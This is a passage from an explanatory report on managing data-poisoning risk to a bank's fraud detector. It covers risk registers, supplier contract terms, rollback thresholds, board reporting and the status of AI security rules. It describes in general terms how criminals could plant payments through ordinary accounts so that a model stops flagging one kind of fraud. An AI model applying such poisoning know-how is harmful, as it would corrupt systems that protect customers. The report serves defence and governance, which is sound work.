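The bank can now write an entry that someone could act on. The version below lists poisoning beside ransomware and supplier failure. The poisoning and ransomware figures come from the earlier loss estimate and breach data, while the supplier figures are invented.

| Field | Poisoned fraud detector | Ransomware | Failure of the main cloud supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
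| What happens | Criminals use ordinary accounts to plant payments, and the detector stops blocking one kind of fraud | Criminals encrypt systems and demand payment | Online banking stops for a day |
| Owner | Head of fraud | Head of security | Head of operations |
| Events a year | 2% (range 0.5% to 10%) | 2% | 10% |
| Mean loss | $5.2 million, without fines or lawsuits | $0.7 million to $1.7 million | $0.5 million |
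| Expected yearly loss | About $100,000 (range $26,000 to $500,000) | $15,000 to $35,000 | $50,000 |
| Basis for frequency | Mostly judgement | Insurance claims | The supplier's record |
| First sign | Score falls in one payment pattern | Ransom note | Service alert |
| Main weakness | One attempt in four would succeed | Untested backups at two branches | No second supplier |
| Insurance | Unconfirmed | Covered, with limits | Covered after 12 hours |
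| Next step | Search training data for linked new accounts within 30 days | Test both backups | Price a second supplier |

The next step in managing poisoning risk is a search rather than a new control, because neither control in the loss estimate was worth $100,000 a year at a frequency of 2%. The search would show whether 2% is too low.

Large companies keep several risk registers and combine them. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft, describes how technology risk registers feed into a single enterprise-wide risk profile. Combining registers can reveal that separate poisoning risks share a cause. For example, the lending department might list a poisoned credit model as a minor risk, and the fraud department might do the same for a poisoned detector. Only someone who reads the two entries together will notice if both models train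 on data from the same provider, in which case one attack could damage both.

### What a supplier should promise

The NSA and its partners suggest that buyers consider requiring suppliers to formally certify that their data and models are free of "known compromised data". The word "known" makes this certification much weaker, because a supplier that never checked for poisoned data could sign it honestly.

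Nathanson and colleagues tested an AI bill of materials, a list of a model's ingredients like those some software suppliers provide. They found that a complete list did not mean anyone understood the model's security, and that many entries rested on publishers' statements that nobody could verify. When they filled in the form for Meta's Llama 3.3 models, many questions required information that was unpublished or unverified. They now recommend asking only for facts that a buyer can check, accepting "undisclosed by publisher" as an answer, and writing separate questions for developers and deployers.

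A contract could apply the same principle through terms like these:

- The supplier names each dataset it used for fine-tuning, with its version and hash.
- It describes how it filtered the data and provides the test results.
- It keeps the exact training data for two years.
- It tells customers within 72 hours if it finds poisoning in a model they use.
- It keeps the previous version available for 90 days after each update.
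- It helps customers investigate, and the contract states who pays.

The 72 hours, 90 days and two years are examples. Megas and colleagues propose similar terms for AI tools used in cyber defence. They say vendors should disclose the scope of their models and data and provide support during incidents. A small company probably won't get such terms from a large model developer, but it can record which terms the developer refused and give the model less freedom to act as a result.

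The Monetary Authority of Singapore holds a bank accountable for the AI in its services even when a third party built it. The Business Times reports that a bank that cannot bring the risk from that AI within its limits should consider restricting, suspending or replacing the service.

### When to switch a model off

The register entry also needs a threshold for action, agreed while nobody is under pressure. A single threshold for switching the system off suits the email filter but not the fraud detector, because full manual review would cost more than the fraud it stopped.

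The bank could instead return to an earlier version of the detector. Suppose the older version misses $5,000 a day of new kinds of fraud, while the current one, if poisoned, would miss $40,000 a day. By the rule used for the email filter, rolling back makes sense once the chance of poisoning exceeds 5,000/40,000, or 12.5%. An unexplained gap between the two detectors' scores might well be enough evidence to justify rolling back.

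The bank should pause retraining only after it has restored a clean version of the detector. If the detector has already been trained on poisoned data, a pause leaves the effect in place and keeps out the newly confirmed frauds that would have corrected the score.

Under the OCC framework, controls can be stricter where failure would have worse consequences, rather than where the technology is more sophisticated. It gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can start payments, which may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Thresholds for restricting a system should also depend on the consequences of failure. An assistant that drafts emails can stay on during an investigation, but one that changes suppliers' bank details should lose that permission at the first serious doubt.

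### What the board needs to see

A board can't judge whether a payment pattern looks suspicious, but it can judge whether managers would notice. A quarterly report could fit on half a page:

- how many models learn from data that outsiders can influence, and how many of those have a named owner;
- for how many the company could reproduce the exact training data;
- how many days pass between a customer's complaint and a corrected training record;
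- how long the last practice rollback took;
- the expected yearly loss, as a range, next to the figures for ransomware and supplier failure.

The number of poisoning incidents belongs there too, but only next to the number of searches, because a zero means little if nobody looked.

The board also has to decide how much loss the company will accept, known as its risk appetite. Megas and colleagues suggest including AI-specific risks in the risk appetite statement and revisiting it often. The OCC doesn't require banks to set a separate risk appetite for AI. A company can include AI risks without a separate risk appetite by setting one limit for fraud losses and counting losses from a poisoned fraud detector against it.

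### Little of this is binding yet

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets the clearest legal duty on poisoning. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate the training data ("data poisoning") or poison pre-trained components. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

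The duty falls mainly on the provider, the Act's word for the organisation that develops a system or has it developed under its own name. A lender that builds its own credit model therefore has to comply. The bank's fraud detector probably isn't covered, because the Act's entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The bank would then have different legal duties for two models that are open to much the same attack. People could also disagree about how much checking the words "where appropriate" require.

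| Document | Status in December 2026 | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems |
| Joint guidance on AI data security | Voluntary | Organisations that use AI |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Voluntary, still a draft | Any organisation |
| MITRE's SAFE-AI | Voluntary | Organisations that secure AI systems |
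| OCC framework | Guide for examiners, no new requirements | Banks that the OCC supervises |
| MAS guidelines | Supervisory expectations, in phases from October 2027 | Financial institutions in Singapore |

The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's widely used Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It proposes a priority for each of the framework's 106 desired outcomes. It gives the origin of data the same weight as the origin of software, which would be a change for purchasing departments that check only software. Public comments on the first draft closed in January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists governance and inconsistent terminology among the themes that participants raised that month.

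NIST held three more working sessions in the spring, but in mid-November its project page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The page is now called *Cyber SI Profile*, because US agencies have begun to use "super intelligence" for what they used to call AI. A company searching for the final version may need to try both names. NIST is also revising its standard taxonomy of attacks. Vassilev and colleagues published a new draft in November 2026, with comments due by 18 December.

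SAFE-AI comes from MITRE, the non-profit behind the ATLAS catalogue of attacks. It links threats to AI systems with the security controls that NIST publishes for federal agencies. A company that already uses those controls can extend them to training data instead of starting a separate programme.

Voluntary guidance can still matter after a loss. *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a law-firm commentary on Mondaq, suggests that the Profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs. A customer's lawyer might ask why the bank kept no clean copy of its training data when NIST had recommended one. The bank would need more than the defense that the advice was optional, such as a dated register entry showing that it had considered the cost of keeping a copy.

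### How many companies do this

There is little evidence on how companies govern AI data in practice, and most of it comes from companies that had already suffered a breach. IBM's 2025 breach report found that, of organisations with an AI-related breach, only 30% had robust checks on training data and 97% lacked proper access controls for AI. Controls should be better at other companies, since those with good controls probably have fewer breaches and so rarely appear in such figures.

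Grosse and colleagues give a more favourable picture, since the companies they studied often restricted access to their training data. Both findings can be true, because a company may guard its main database well and still let any employee connect an AI tool to it. Neither source shows how many companies could restore last month's clean data on demand, which would measure readiness better than whether they have a policy.

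The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. That figure covers every kind of AI risk, including damage to reputation, so it doesn't show how many companies reported data poisoning. A company that lists data poisoning as a possible threat gains some protection against later claims that it hid the risk. It doesn't have to reveal whether anyone checks its training data, and it has a reasonable motive not to, since the details would also help an attacker.

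Actual incidents could easily stay out of company filings. Rules that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 require a listed company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The definition covers "unauthorized" occurrences on or through the company's information systems. The bank's lawyers could argue that ordinary payments from open accounts were authorised, much as its insurer might. The bank may not need that argument. If its annual profit is $500 million, a loss of $4.8 million is less than 1% of that and probably not material. Poisoning on that scale could happen at several listed banks without appearing in their reports to investors.
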